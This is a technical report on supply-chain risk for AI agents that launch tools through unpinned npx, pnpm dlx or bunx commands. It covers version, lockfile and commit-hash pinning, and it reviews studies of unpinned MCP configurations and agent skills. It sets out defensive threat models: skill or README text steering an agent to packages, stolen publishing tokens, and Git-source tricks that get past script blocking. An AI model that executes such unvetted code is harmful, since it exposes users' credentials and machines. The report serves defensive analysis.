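# Unpinned Package Runners and Commit Pinning: Supply-Chain Risk for AI Agents

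## What happens when an agent calls a package runner

A package runner is a command that downloads a code package, if the machine does not already have it, and immediately runs a program from it. The best known is npx, which comes with npm, the standard package manager for the JavaScript runtime Node.js. The package managers pnpm and Bun have their own versions, pnpm dlx and bunx. Developers have used these commands for years to try tools without installing them. AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on a computer) now use them too, to start the tools they rely on and to run whatever a task seems to need.

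The command often names a package but no version. The runner then executes whatever code the name points to at that moment, so whoever controls the name can change what runs on other people's machines without having access to them. Security engineers call this a supply-chain risk.

### Packages, registries and the tools of an agent

A package is a folder of code with a file called package.json, which gives the package's name, its version and its dependencies, meaning the other packages it needs. The packages that those dependencies need in turn are called transitive dependencies. Authors publish packages to a registry, a server from which other people download them by name. npm runs the large public registry for JavaScript, and all three runners use it by default.

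Each release on the registry has a version number, such as 1.4.2. The registry also keeps tags, which are labels that a publisher can move from one release to another. The tag "latest" normally points to the newest stable release. Packages usually declare their dependencies as version ranges, such as "1.4 or anything later in the 1 series". Tags, ranges and bare names, such as `some-tool` in `npx some-tool`, are all mutable references, meaning that the release they point to can change.

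The "bin" field in package.json lists the commands that the package provides and the file each one runs. The "scripts" field can contain install scripts, which are shell commands that the package manager may run automatically during installation. Install scripts have legitimate uses. Bun's example is node-sass, which uses one to build a platform-specific binary. They also let a malicious package run code before anyone has used the package.

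Agents can use two kinds of add-on, MCP servers and agent skills. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for requests between agent applications and tools. For example, a server might read code repositories or send email. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Those instructions can include runner commands for the agent to execute.

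A typical configuration that starts an MCP server through npx looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "some-tool": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "some-tool"]
    }
  }
}
```

The user pastes these lines into the settings of an agent application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The application then runs `npx -y some-tool` each time it starts the server. Chi claims in *npx MCP server install is not installation* that every getting-started guide promotes this pattern. The pattern is common, but "every" may be exaggerated, since Chi writes for Archestra, a company that sells a curated registry of MCP servers.

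### From the command to running code

In *npx Used Confusion and It’s Super Effective*, V.M. (2026), who writes for the security research firm Lupin & Holmes, used the source code of npm 11.15.0 to trace what npx does. In the command `npx -y some-tool`, the `-y` flag answers yes in advance to a confirmation question.

npx first looks for a command called some-tool that is already on the machine. It checks the folder node_modules/.bin, where installed packages place their commands, in the current directory, then in the directory above, and so on up to the root of the disk. After that it checks the folder for commands installed globally. If it finds a file of the right name, it runs that file and the sequence ends there, with nothing downloaded.

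If npx finds none, it treats "some-tool" as the name of a package instead of a command. The two names can differ. A package called `@company/tool` can provide a command called `tool`, and the owner of `@company/tool` may not own the package called `tool` on the public registry. V.M. identifies this switch as the weak point of the design, since anyone can register a name that nobody has taken.

Given a package name, npx searches the packages installed in the project and then those installed globally. According to npm's version 12 documentation, a name without a version matches whatever version the project has, while a name with a version matches only a local copy with exactly that name and version.

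When the project does not have the package, npx queries the registry to find which release the name currently refers to. The registry returns a manifest, which lists that release's version, its dependencies, and the address of its file. This is usually the release tagged "latest". However, package authors can state which versions of Node.js a release supports, and since version 10.8.2 npm has preferred a release that supports the user's Node.js version over the one tagged "latest". Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) gives an example in which version 2.0.0 of a package supports Node.js from 22.14 up to but excluding 23, and an old version, 1.3.0, states no requirement. On Node.js 24, npm skips 2.0.0 and every other release with the same limit, and installs 1.3.0, because it treats a release with no stated requirement as compatible with every Node.js version.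 Most popular packages set only a minimum Node.js version, so they avoid this problem.

Next, npx checks its cache, a folder inside npm's cache that is separate from the user's projects. Each request gets a subfolder, named with the first 16 hexadecimal characters of a SHA-512 digest of the request's text, so `some-tool` and `some-tool@1.4.2` have separate subfolders even when both contain the same release. If the subfolder already holds the release the registry specified, npx runs it immediately.

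Otherwise it downloads the release and resolves its dependencies. For every range in the manifest, it picks a release that fits, then does the same for that release's dependencies until the tree is complete. npx builds this tree for the cache folder, not for the project where the user ran the command, so the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the project's tree, does not apply. One name on the command line can bring in code from many publishers that the command doesn't show.

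During installation, the package manager runs any install scripts its policy allows (for npm, none by default since version 12). Then npx puts the new commands at the front of the shell's search path and starts the tool. If the package provides one command, npx runs it. If it provides several, npx runs the one that matches the package's name, or stops with an error if none match.

The tool runs with the user's permissions. On a developer's machine, according to Chi, that gives it access to the shell's environment variables, where people often keep access keys, and to the folders that hold credentials for Amazon's cloud and for remote logins. npx adds no sandbox, so any container or separate account has to be set up independently. Blocking install scripts gives little protection, because a hostile publisher can put the same code in the program the runner starts.

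The position of a flag can also change which package such a command fetches. npx applies only the flags before the package name and passes the rest to the tool. `npm exec`, the longer form of the same command, parses flags anywhere unless they follow a double hyphen. In npm's own example, `npx foo@latest bar --package=@npmcli/foo` fetches the package foo, but replacing `npx` with `npm exec` makes the command fetch @npmcli/foo.

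### Whether npx fetches the newest release at every start

Secondary sources disagree about whether npx downloads a package again on each run. Chi writes that the MCP pattern downloads code every time the client starts. *Why you should clear your NPX cache?*, the description of a small package that empties the cache, claims that npx keeps a tool "in the cache forever" and never detects an update. My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Agent Runs Stale Code* similarly warns that users keep running an old version of a server after its author has fixed it.

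In current npm, an unpinned npx command checks what the package name resolves to and downloads only if that differs from the cached copy, so both sides are wrong. The clearest evidence is the description of a fix that npm (2026) merged in April for a bug that made npx reinstall packages in local folders on every run. According to that description, npx handles packages from the registry by comparing the address recorded for the cached copy with the address in the manifest, and skips installation if they match.

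This does not hinder an attacker. If a publisher moves "latest" to a new release overnight, the client runs that release the next time it starts. Chi is wrong about the mechanics but right that anyone who can publish under that name, including a thief with a stolen access token, can change what the client runs tomorrow.

However, if the project already contains a copy of the package, npx uses that copy instead of the registry's, whatever its age. npm also caches registry responses for a time. Its documentation describes a setting, `prefer-online`, that forces an immediate check for updates, which implies that the default can lag a little. The comparison covers only the requested package. When it matches, npx installs nothing, so the dependencies stay at the releases npx chose the first time, even if newer ones exist.

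People using older versions of npm may well have seen the stale copies they complained about. npm's *Releases* (2025) lists a fix in version 11.2.0, from March 2025, that made npx update its cache where possible when the request is a version range. The same release added `npm cache npx` commands for listing and deleting cached tools.

### Whether npx waits for an answer

npm introduced the confirmation prompt with the rewrite of npx in version 7, and its documentation gives the reason: people mistype package names. Someone at a terminal who requests a package that npx has to install sees the package's name and a question, "Ok to proceed?". The default answer is yes, so pressing Enter is enough. The question lists the requested package and none of its dependencies, and it does not appear at all when the cache already holds the right release.

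According to npm's current documentation, npx proceeds as if the user had typed `--yes` when no terminal is attached to standard input or when it detects a continuous-integration environment (a server that builds and tests code automatically). The code that V.M. reproduces does the same. It logs a warning that the package is missing and will be installed, then continues. This contradicts My Weird Prompts, which advises developers to add `-y` because an MCP server will otherwise hang, waiting for a reply that nobody can give. That belief may come from an older edition of npm's documentation, which mentions the prompt but not the exception.

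An application that starts a local MCP server normally communicates with it through pipes, not a terminal. The `-y` in the configuration above is therefore mostly redundant, and deleting it does not make npx ask a person for approval. The `--no` flag prevents installation by making npx fail with an error if a package is missing. If a coding agent runs commands in an emulated terminal, npx would print its confirmation prompt, but the agent would answer it.

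### How the three runners differ

The table compares npm's documentation for version 12 with pnpm's and Bun's documentation as of November 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced npm 12 on 7 July. The pnpm entries come from pnpm's *pnx* (pnx is a newer name for pnpm dlx) and *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. The Bun entries come from Bun's page on bunx and its *Add a trusted dependency*.

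| | npx (npm 12, July 2026) | pnpm dlx (November 2026) | bunx (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache lifetime | No fixed period; npx compares the cached copy with the release that the registry names | Reuses cached installs; the page on the command gives no period | Checks for newer releases once a day, or on every run with `@latest` |
| Confirmation prompt | Yes, in a terminal; without one, npx proceeds | None documented for the package itself; in a terminal, a prompt about dependencies' blocked scripts | None documented |
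| Install scripts by default | Off | On for the requested package, off for its dependencies | Off, except for a built-in list of popular npm packages |
| Git sources | Off unless the user sets `allow-git` | Accepted for the requested package, blocked for transitive dependencies | None documented for bunx |

A Git source is a package that comes straight from a code repository instead of a registry. The entry for npx is partly inferred. GitHub's announcement refers to `npm install`, but npm's *Config* describes `allow-git` as a limit on npm in general, and a user reported to npm in May 2026 that the similar setting for local folders also stopped npx commands. The Git setting probably behaves the same way.

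Because bunx checks for new releases daily, a bad release can take up to a day to reach a regular user, and so can a fix. The check also covers the tool's dependencies, which npx doesn't update unless the tool itself has changed. If the registry is unreachable, bunx prints a warning and runs the cached version.

pnpm departs furthest from the other two. By default it refuses releases less than a day old, and this limit applies to pnpm dlx as well, so "the newest release" there means the newest one that has been public for a day. The runner also ignores several settings of the project in which the user calls it, among them `overrides`, with which a project can force a particular version of a dependency. That protects the user from a hostile project folder, but it also means that a version the project has carefully fixed does not carry over to the tool. Since version 12, moreover, `pnx yarn@4`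 provides Yarn 4 itself and not the npm package called yarn, so the same words can run different code depending on the runner.

Even the documentation can mislead readers about what counts as a fixed version. pnpm's page presents `pnx create-vue@next` as a way to request an exact version, but "next" is a tag that the publisher can move to another version at any time.

### What an agent changes

None of these mechanisms are new, and V.M. calls the resulting attack a predictable outcome of how npx resolves names. However, the safeguards are designed for a person typing commands. The prompt is meant to catch typing errors, and agents usually run in environments where it does not appear.

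An agent also calls runners more often and in less consistent environments. V.M. points out that the local lookup depends on the current directory, so outside the project folder npx doesn't find the project's copy of a command and turns to the registry. A developer mostly works in one folder with everything installed, but an agent may start each task in a fresh copy of a repository with nothing installed. In that copy, a command that would run a local file on the developer's laptop sends a request to the public registry instead.

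A developer usually types the name of a tool they already know, but an agent may take the name from a README file, a web page, an error message or a skill's instructions. Anyone who can write to those texts can suggest a package to the agent. The agent may also get the name from its language model alone, with no guarantee that the package exists or that the expected people own it.

An agent may check little of what a package runner produces, as a case reported by Microsoft shows. Microsoft staff had an agent set up a project with SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit for web components. The agent ran npx without specifying a version on a machine whose Node.js was outside the supported range, and npm fell back from version 1.23.0 to 1.11.0, published in July 2020. Microsoft says the agent had information showing that 1.23.0 was the latest release. The agent continued with the task because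 the command finished without an error and the files appeared. This is a single observation, and the release was old rather than hostile, but a hostile release that produced the expected files would have given the agent just as little reason to stop.

V.M. goes further and asserts that an agent will never question whether a package ought to exist. This claim is inferred from how agents work, not tested in a trial, and it is too strong as a general statement. Models can refuse a command, and many agent applications ask the user before running one. A bad command is harder to catch in a configuration file, because the user approves it once, by pasting it in, and the application runs it on every later start before the model can inspect it. Chi and Microsoft both recommend writing an exact version into the command, as in `some-tool@1.2.3`. This fixes the version of that package, but its dependencies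 can still be any versions their ranges allow at the time of installation.

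## What a version number, an integrity hash and a commit hash each fix

A version number selects one release of one package. An integrity hash identifies the exact bytes of a downloaded file, and a commit hash identifies the source files in a Git repository at one point in its history. A command that names any of these can still run different code later, because the tool's dependencies can change. A complete lockfile prevents that, but npx ignores most lockfiles.

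The table shows who can change the tool's own code on a machine that has never run the tool. It leaves out dependencies, which can change under every kind of reference except the lockfile.

| Reference | Example | Who can change the tool's own code | What npm checks on download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | `some-tool` | Anyone who can publish the package or move its tags | The file, against a hash the registry supplies |
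| Tag "latest" | `some-tool@latest` | Anyone who can publish the package or move its tags | The file, against a hash the registry supplies |
| Version range | `some-tool@^1.4.0` | Anyone who can publish a release inside the range | The file, against a hash the registry supplies |
| Exact version | `some-tool@1.4.2` | The registry's operator | The file, against a hash the registry supplies |
| Lockfile with integrity hashes | `package-lock.json` | Anyone who can edit the lockfile | Every registry file, against a hash in the lockfile |
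| Git branch | `github:owner/some-tool#main` | Anyone who can push to the branch | No hash chosen in advance |
| Git tag | `github:owner/some-tool#v1.4.2` | Anyone who can move the tag | No hash chosen in advance |
| Short commit hash | `github:owner/some-tool#3fa9c1e` | Anyone who can create a branch or tag with that name | At most the characters given |
| Full commit hash | The same address with all 40 characters | Nobody, if Git itself fetches the files; otherwise the hosting service | The full hash, if Git itself fetches the files |

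In a Git address, the part after `#` selects the code. According to npm's documentation, npm uses the repository's default branch if that part is missing, and `#semver:^1.4.0` makes it look for a matching version among the repository's tags and other references. The default branch and the matching reference can both later point to a different commit.

### Why an exact version depends on the registry

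Whoever publishes a package can change what a tag or a range selects. An exact version prevents this because the registry accepts each version number of a package only once. According to npm's publishing manual, nobody can reuse a name and version, even after the release is removed. When npm announced the rule, it added that the rule still applies after a change of owner, so a stranger who takes the name of a deleted package cannot publish under its old version numbers.

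A publisher can therefore make a pinned command fail but can't make it run different code. If 1.4.2 is removed from the registry, a fresh `npx some-tool@1.4.2` fails. npm also restricts removal, and its conditions include fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week and a single owner. But the rule against reusing version numbers protects only numbers that have already been used. If an agent invents a version that doesn't exist, such as `some-tool@1.4.3`, the next person to publish under that name can decide what it contains.

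The protection is a rule that the registry's server enforces, and the announcement mentions a server administrator as the one way around it. A company's private registry may follow a different rule. npm does check the downloaded file, but on a first run that check does not protect against tampering by the registry. According to the manual for *pacote*, the library npm uses to download packages, the expected hash is part of the release's manifest, which comes from the same registry as the file. A registry that served an altered 1.4.2 could send a matching hash with it, and a machine with no earlier record would have nothing else to compare it with.

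npm's library can also verify a signature on the manifest when a caller turns that option on. The signing key belongs to the registry, so the signature can expose tampering by a mirror in between but not by the registry itself. Still, an attacker who has stolen one publisher's access token cannot do any of this, which makes an exact version a large improvement over a bare name.

### What an integrity hash adds

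When an author publishes a package, npm version 5 or later computes a SHA-512 digest of the archive and sends it to the registry, along with a digest from the older SHA-1 algorithm. Changing a single byte of the archive changes both digests.

A lockfile stores this digest outside the registry. An entry in package-lock.json looks like this, with the digest shortened:

```json
"node_modules/library": {
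  "version": "2.0.9",
  "resolved": "https://registry.npmjs.org/library/-/library-2.0.9.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-Xk3v..."
}
```

On a later install, npm compares the downloaded file with the stored digest and stops with the error EINTEGRITY if they differ. The registry can still withhold the file but cannot replace it unnoticed. Anyone who can edit the lockfile can still change which code is installed, and in many projects that includes the coding agent. Some package managers have also had flaws in how they apply lockfiles.

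A user cannot get this protection by adding a digest to an npx command, because npm's package specifiers have no place for one. A matching digest also does not show that a file is safe. If the newest release was malicious when somebody created the lockfile, the lockfile contains the digest of the malicious file, which will pass the integrity check on every later install.

### How Git computes a commit hash

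Git stores a file's contents as an object called a blob, a folder as a tree, and a saved state of the project as a commit. It names each object by the digest of a short header followed by the object's contents. The header consists of the object's type, its size in bytes and a zero byte, written NUL below. Most repositories use SHA-1, whose 160-bit digest is written as 40 hexadecimal characters. Git also supports SHA-256, whose digest is written as 64.

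```
blob hash   = SHA1("blob "   + size + NUL + contents of the file)
tree hash   = SHA1("tree "   + size + NUL + mode, name and hash of each entry)
commit hash = SHA1("commit " + size + NUL + text of the commit)
```

A file containing the word "hello" and a line break is six bytes long, so its header is "blob 6" plus a zero byte. Its hash is `ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a` on every computer, whatever the file is called, because Git stores the name in the tree.

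The text of a commit is short. This invented example has shortened hashes:

```
tree 9f3c02...
parent 41d7be...
author Ana Example <ana@example.com> 1767225600 +0000
committer Ana Example <ana@example.com> 1767225600 +0000

Release 1.4.2
```

The "tree" line in a commit holds the hash of the project's top folder. If somebody changes one character in `src/index.js`, the file's blob gets a new hash. The tree for `src` contains that hash, so its own hash changes too. The top tree contains the hash of `src`, so its hash and the commit's "tree" line also change. Any edit to any file therefore changes the commit hash, as does renaming a file or making it executable.

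The "parent" line holds the hash of the preceding commit. A merge has several such lines, and the first commit in a repository has none. Each commit's hash depends on its parents' hashes, so rewriting an old commit changes the hash of every commit built on it. Two commits with identical files can have different hashes, for example because somebody made the second one a minute later.

A branch or tag is a name that Git maps to a commit hash. Pushing to a branch moves it to a new commit. A tag normally stays on the same commit, but Docker points out that someone can delete a tag and recreate it on another commit. Attackers have done this. Docker therefore now records a full commit hash for each local MCP server in its registry and builds the server from that commit.

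### Why the short form is weaker

Git users often write only the first seven characters of a commit hash. Git accepts this if only one commit in the repository starts with them, but it first looks for a branch or tag with that name. Someone with write access could create a branch called `3fa9c1e`, and a request for `#3fa9c1e` would then return the branch. If the request contains all 40 characters, Git treats them as a hash.

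A short hash of seven hexadecimal characters has about 268 million possible values. An attacker with an ordinary computer can match one in minutes by varying the message of a new commit. If both commits are in the repository, Git reports that the short hash is ambiguous and stops. If the attacker can also remove the original commit, the short hash leads to the replacement. Matching an existing commit's full hash would require a far more serious break of the hash function than any known for SHA-1.

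What npm verifies also depends on how it downloads the files. When Git fetches a commit, it recomputes the hash of each object, so the server cannot send altered files under the old hash. For a full commit hash on GitHub and similar services, however, npm normally downloads an archive of the commit over HTTPS. The archive contains ordinary files instead of Git objects, and npm does not recompute the commit hash from them. The user then depends on the hosting service to return the right commit, much as a user of an exact version depends on the registry.

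### What a commit hash leaves out

A commit's author line is text that anyone can set to any name and email address. The commit hash proves that nobody has changed the line since, but it does not prove that the named person wrote the code. A cryptographic signature on the commit can provide evidence of that if the author added one and the user checks it. On some hosting services, a commit from somebody's fork (a separate copy of the repository) is also reachable through the original project's URL, so the owner's name in the URL does not prove that the owner accepted the commit.

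A commit hash is equally valid for good and bad code. Docker argues that an audit of a commit stays valid because the commit cannot change afterwards. This is true of the files in the repository, but it is true of the whole program only if the auditor also examined the dependencies and the build uses the same ones.

The commit contains package.json, including the text `"library": "^2.0.0"`, but not the release that npm will choose for that range. It also doesn't contain anything the program downloads after it starts, such as a binary, a plug-in or instructions from a server. An agent skill can have this problem even if it contains no program. If its text tells the agent to run `npx other-tool`, a commit hash fixes that text, but the publisher of other-tool still decides what the agent executes.

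### How a pinned tool can install a hostile dependency

Suppose version 1.4.2 of a tool lists `"library": "^2.0.0"` in its package.json. The caret allows any release from 2.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. On Monday the newest release of the library is 2.0.9, which is harmless. On Tuesday somebody steals the library author's access token and publishes a hostile 2.0.10, which becomes "latest". The tool's author has done nothing, and the 1.4.2 file is unchanged.

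The table shows what npm 12 installs on Tuesday, assuming no release-age limit and no dependencies bundled inside the tool.

| How the user starts the tool on Tuesday | Tool | Library |
|---|---|---|
| `npx -y some-tool@1.4.2` on a new machine | 1.4.2 | 2.0.10, hostile |
| npx with the full commit hash of 1.4.2, on a new machine that allows Git sources | Code of that commit | 2.0.10, hostile |
| `npx -y some-tool@1.4.2` on a machine that ran it on Monday | 1.4.2 from the npx cache | 2.0.9 from the npx cache |
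| From a project installed with Monday's complete lockfile | 1.4.2 | 2.0.9 |

On a new machine, npm installs the attacker's release, 2.0.10, whether the tool is pinned by exact version or by commit hash. npm reads the range, queries the registry for releases that fit, and picks 2.0.10. The file passes the check against the registry's hash because it is the file that the attacker published. The hostile code runs when the tool loads the library, so it needs no install script.

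The lockfile gives a different result because it contains an entry for the library as well as the tool. npm downloads 2.0.9 without looking for the newest release that fits, then compares the download with Monday's digest.

The cached copy also avoids the attack, but only by luck, and caching can also prolong an infection. npx reinstalls a cached tool only when the requested package has changed, so a machine that first ran the tool on Tuesday will probably keep 2.0.10 even after npm has removed it from the registry. If the command gives an exact version, the hostile library stays until somebody changes the version or clears the cache, whereas with a bare name the tool's next release would at least trigger a new install.

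An early npm manual describes this problem with a package A that depends on B, which depends on C. A's author can require an exact version of B but cannot refuse a new version of C when B has not changed. npm created the `npm shrinkwrap` command, which writes a lockfile, to solve this.

With npx, an MCP client's configuration fixes the version of the top package but not of its dependencies. Advice on MCP servers sometimes overlooks this. Chi, in *Pin your MCP server versions*, describes a version pin as a contract under which the client runs the named build "and nothing else", and compares the configuration file to a lockfile. Chi's advice for servers in containers is stronger, because a digest of a container image covers both the tool and its installed dependencies.

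### Which lockfiles npm honours when npx runs a tool

The project's own package-lock.json does not apply to a tool that npx fetches. The tool's author probably has a package-lock.json too, but npm leaves it out of published packages. If npx fetches the tool from Git, the repository includes the file, but npm reads a package-lock.json only at the root of the project it is installing. The tool's lockfile may apply during a local build of the tool, but it does not control the dependencies in npx's cache.

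Until version 11, npm made an exception for lockfiles that authors published under the name npm-shrinkwrap.json, and followed them when somebody installed the package. npm's documentation recommended publishing one for command-line tools and background programs, but strongly discouraged it for libraries because users would lose control over updates to transitive dependencies. In the example, a shrinkwrap file listing library 2.0.9 would have stopped npm from installing the hostile release.

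npm 12 removed this. According to npm's changelog, the program no longer loads npm-shrinkwrap.json, either at the root of a project or inside a dependency's archive. The same command, `npx some-tool@1.4.2`, can therefore install a fixed tree under npm 11 and a newly resolved one under npm 12. The newer version is safer in most respects, but for tools that shipped a shrinkwrap file it removed a working defence.

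The changelog suggests `bundleDependencies` as a replacement. This setting puts copies of the named dependencies inside the tool's archive. If library 2.0.9 is bundled, npm does not choose a release for it, and the tool's integrity hash covers both the tool and the library. However, the tool's author has to set this up and must publish a new release whenever a bundled library needs a security fix.

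A user can get a complete lockfile without the author's help by installing the tool in a local project instead of letting npx fetch it. The user creates a small project for the agent's tools, installs `some-tool@1.4.2` there, keeps the resulting package-lock.json, and runs `npm ci` on each machine. That command installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile and package.json don't match. Running `npx --no some-tool` in that folder then starts the local copy or fails. If an agent application starts its servers from another folder, its configuration can use the full path of the command in `node_modules/.bin`.

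For people who want to keep a single command, npm's `before` setting is a partial substitute for a lockfile. It restricts the whole dependency tree to releases that existed on a given date. npm documents it for `npm install`, and npx accepts npm's settings, so `npx --before=<date> some-tool@1.4.2` should reject the library version released on Tuesday if the date is Monday's. This is weaker than a lockfile because it relies on the registry's publication times and stores no hashes.

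### A registry archive compared with a Git source

Someone who wants to run reviewed code may prefer to install from Git, because reviewers read the repository. A package's author builds the registry archive separately, often by translating the source into another form of JavaScript and leaving out tests, and then uploads it. npm does not require the archive to match the public repository. Someone who stole a publishing token could upload an archive with an extra file without changing the repository, so nobody reviewing the repository would see it.

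A practical advantage of the archive is that everyone who downloads 1.4.2 gets the same bytes, already built. A Git source may need building on the user's machine. In that case, pacote runs the package's `prepare` script to imitate what the author would have published, according to its npm manual. Before running the script, npm installs the package's dependencies and its devDependencies, which are tools needed only for development, such as compilers, according to npm's installation manual. A Git install can therefore download and run packages that a user of the registry archive would never download.

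*Install npm packages via git* quotes npm's documentation on what triggers a build of a Git dependency. The triggers include `prepare`, `prepack`, `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall` and the use of workspaces (several packages in one repository). Because local builds can differ in detail between machines, npm does not check an integrity hash for Git dependencies, even if a lockfile contains one. The lockfile fixes a Git dependency by its commit instead.

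Git sources also opened a way around script blocking. GitHub warned in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) that a Git dependency can include an .npmrc file, which holds npm settings, including the path of the Git program. A hostile file could make npm run another program instead, even when the user had told npm to ignore all scripts. A commit hash keeps that file from changing, but it protects the user only if somebody looked for the file when reviewing the commit.

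This is why npm 12 refuses Git sources by default. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), it also blocks the `prepare` scripts of Git dependencies unless the user allows them. A tool that needs compiling may then fail to start after a Git install because its compiled files are missing.

The refusal also covers commit pins. In September 2026, in the forum thread *Narrat not installing*, a user of a game engine posted an error message showing that npm had refused to fetch a Git dependency whose address ended in a full commit hash. The user reported that `npm install --allow-git=all` solved the problem, and Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* gives the same flag. That flag permits every Git source in the tree, including transitive dependencies that follow a branch. The value `root` permits only Git packages that the project itself requests.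 With npx, `root` should allow the tool named in the command and refuse Git sources among its dependencies, although npm's documentation does not include this example.

npm 12 therefore accepts `npx some-tool`, where the publisher can change the code at any time, and refuses the same tool at a fixed commit. The default is reasonable as a defence against what Git sources can do during installation, but it is no guide to how firmly a reference fixes the code. For running the same code again, registry archives with a complete lockfile give the stronger guarantee, since npm checks each file in the tree. A commit hash is more useful to somebody who wants to know which source a reviewer read, provided that the dependencies and the build receive the same attention.

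## How common unpinned commands are, and how scanners rate them

In a September 2026 study of public code repositories, about a quarter of those that configured MCP servers started at least one server from a package without naming a version. Studies of agent skills have mostly counted other things, such as missing lockfiles. Most skills that use npm packages have no lockfile.

Scanners usually report an unpinned command as a medium risk, and some remove the finding if an exact version is added. A full commit hash satisfies OpenSSF Scorecard when it rates GitHub workflows, but it is unclear from Snyk's and Mondoo's published rules how a hash affects their ratings. A pin prevents later changes to the code but does not show that anyone has checked it.

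### Unpinned servers in MCP configurations

*We Scanned 101 MCP Server Configs. Two-Thirds Had Security Issues* describes a March 2026 scan by mcprotect, a company with a scanner to promote. The scan covered configurations copied from the official documentation of 101 MCP servers. For 63 of the servers (62%), the configuration ran an npm package without a version, usually as `npx -y` followed by a bare name. mcprotect rated each case as medium.

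This is weak evidence about what people run. mcprotect does not explain how it chose the 101 servers, and it weights them equally regardless of how many users each has. It examined setup guides rather than users' machines, so it does not measure how many people add a version after pasting the example. Its totals are also inconsistent, with 64 findings in the introduction and 77 in the results.

The 62% may be too low for the servers in the sample. According to mcprotect, almost all of the 38 configurations without findings used uvx, Docker or remote hosting. But uvx is the Python counterpart of npx, and a package name without a version is a mutable reference there too. Unless all the uvx commands specified versions, the scanner missed some unpinned commands.

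Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample and a more careful method in *Scanning the Harness*. They searched for agent configurations on GitHub using topic labels, README files, curated lists and plug-in marketplaces, and kept 3,171 of 9,295 candidate repositories. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were "setups", which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP configuration.

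Their scanner found an unpinned MCP package in 260 setups, which is 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of the 1,063 that had any MCP configuration. Each repository counts once, no matter how many unpinned servers it declares.

The team wrote a second program to check the scanner's results, and it reproduced all 961 findings of this kind. They excluded 12 of the 272 flagged repositories, for reasons such as test files, templates and packages that the project already contained. Counting all 272 would raise the share only from 24.5% to 25.6%.

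Errors that both programs share are harder to rule out. In a different category, both misread how the agent application Claude Code treats permissions for the `find` command, and the team had to remove 62 findings. The team did not measure how many unpinned packages the scanner missed. It probably missed some, because MCP has no standard place for its settings. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that the most common file name, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7% of the repositories that keep their server list in a file.

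The 62% and 24.5% figures measure different things. Each of mcprotect's configurations starts one server in the way its author suggests. A repository in the larger study may start several servers and counts if even one package is unpinned, which should raise that study's figure, but it is still much lower. Perhaps teams add versions before they commit a configuration to a shared repository, or perhaps more of them use remote servers, which have no package version for the user to pin. The share of unpinned commands among all package-runner commands would help to decide between these explanations, but neither source reports it.

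Neither sample covers settings that people keep only on their own machines, where pasted `npx -y` lines usually end up. The larger study also leaves out repositories whose only agent component is an MCP configuration. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, argues that curated samples and repository data give biased estimates of real exposure, and measures live servers over the internet instead. That method also misses local setups, because a server started by npx on a laptop is not reachable from outside.

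The 24.5% is therefore the best available figure for public repositories that advertise their agent tooling. It describes what the files declare, not what npx downloads at each start. Kapner and colleagues also found 67 setups that approve broad classes of commands, such as package runners, in advance. An agent in such a setup may be able to run an unpinned command without asking anyone.

### Unpinned commands inside agent skills

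Mondoo, a security company that publishes checks of public skills, reported 12 unpinned npx commands in find-skills, a skill from Vercel's public collection. Its example is `npx skills`, the program that installs other skills. The count therefore probably reflects how often the instructions mention this one package.

Pinning that package would fix only half the problem. One command in the skill has the form `npx skills add <owner/repo@skill> -g -y`. The text after the `@` is a skill name, not a version number, so a pinned installer would still download whatever the repository contains that day.

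Wider counts of skills vary with what the researchers looked for. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that 156 skills had unpinned dependencies and 67 fetched scripts from external addresses. Kapner and colleagues put that study's sample at 31,132 skills, so the first figure would be about 0.5% if it covers the whole sample. But the study's examples of unpinned dependencies are lists of Python packages in requirements files. A skill with instructions to run `npx some-tool` has no such list, so it may not appear in the count.

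Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills that the ClawHub registry held in March 2026. Of the 4,259 skills with npm dependencies, 2,966 (69.6%) had no lockfile, so the versions of their transitive dependencies can change. They report that more than 90% of mainstream npm projects have a lockfile.

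In the same study, researchers searched for risky installation commands, such as downloading a script and passing it straight to the shell. After correcting for false matches by hand, they estimated that 910 skills had such a command in SKILL.md, the file of instructions that the agent reads, and only about 40 had one in an installation script. These counts don't include npx commands, but a scanner that reads only scripts and package manifests would probably miss most of those too.

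Reading a single skill is not enough either, because skills reuse other skills. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to trace these links and applied it to 1.43 million skills. Of the npm packages it found, 71.87% came in through a reused skill and were missing from the top-level skill's declared dependencies. A person or scanner reviewing only the top-level skill would miss the commands or version ranges that bring those packages in.

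All these figures count files. The one estimate of how often agents install packages comes from Bloom Security, the firm that found a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing system, and is based on telemetry from dozens of organisations. Bloom estimated that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical endpoint (a computer that an organisation manages) and close to 350, or more than ten a day, on a developer's machine, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. Neither number includes dependencies.

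Bloom adds that these installations usually happen without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. The estimate does not separate package runners from ordinary installation commands, or pinned packages from unpinned ones. The organisations may be unusual, since they all let a security firm collect this data. Even if the true number were several times smaller, nobody could review each installation by hand.

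### How a skill records its own version

A skill also has its own version, which most skill formats record poorly. According to *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), the Agent Skills specification requires only a name and a description, while a version and other metadata are optional. Under the specification, scripts should either document their dependencies or fetch them, so the full set of code may not be known when the user installs the skill, or even when the agent first opens it.

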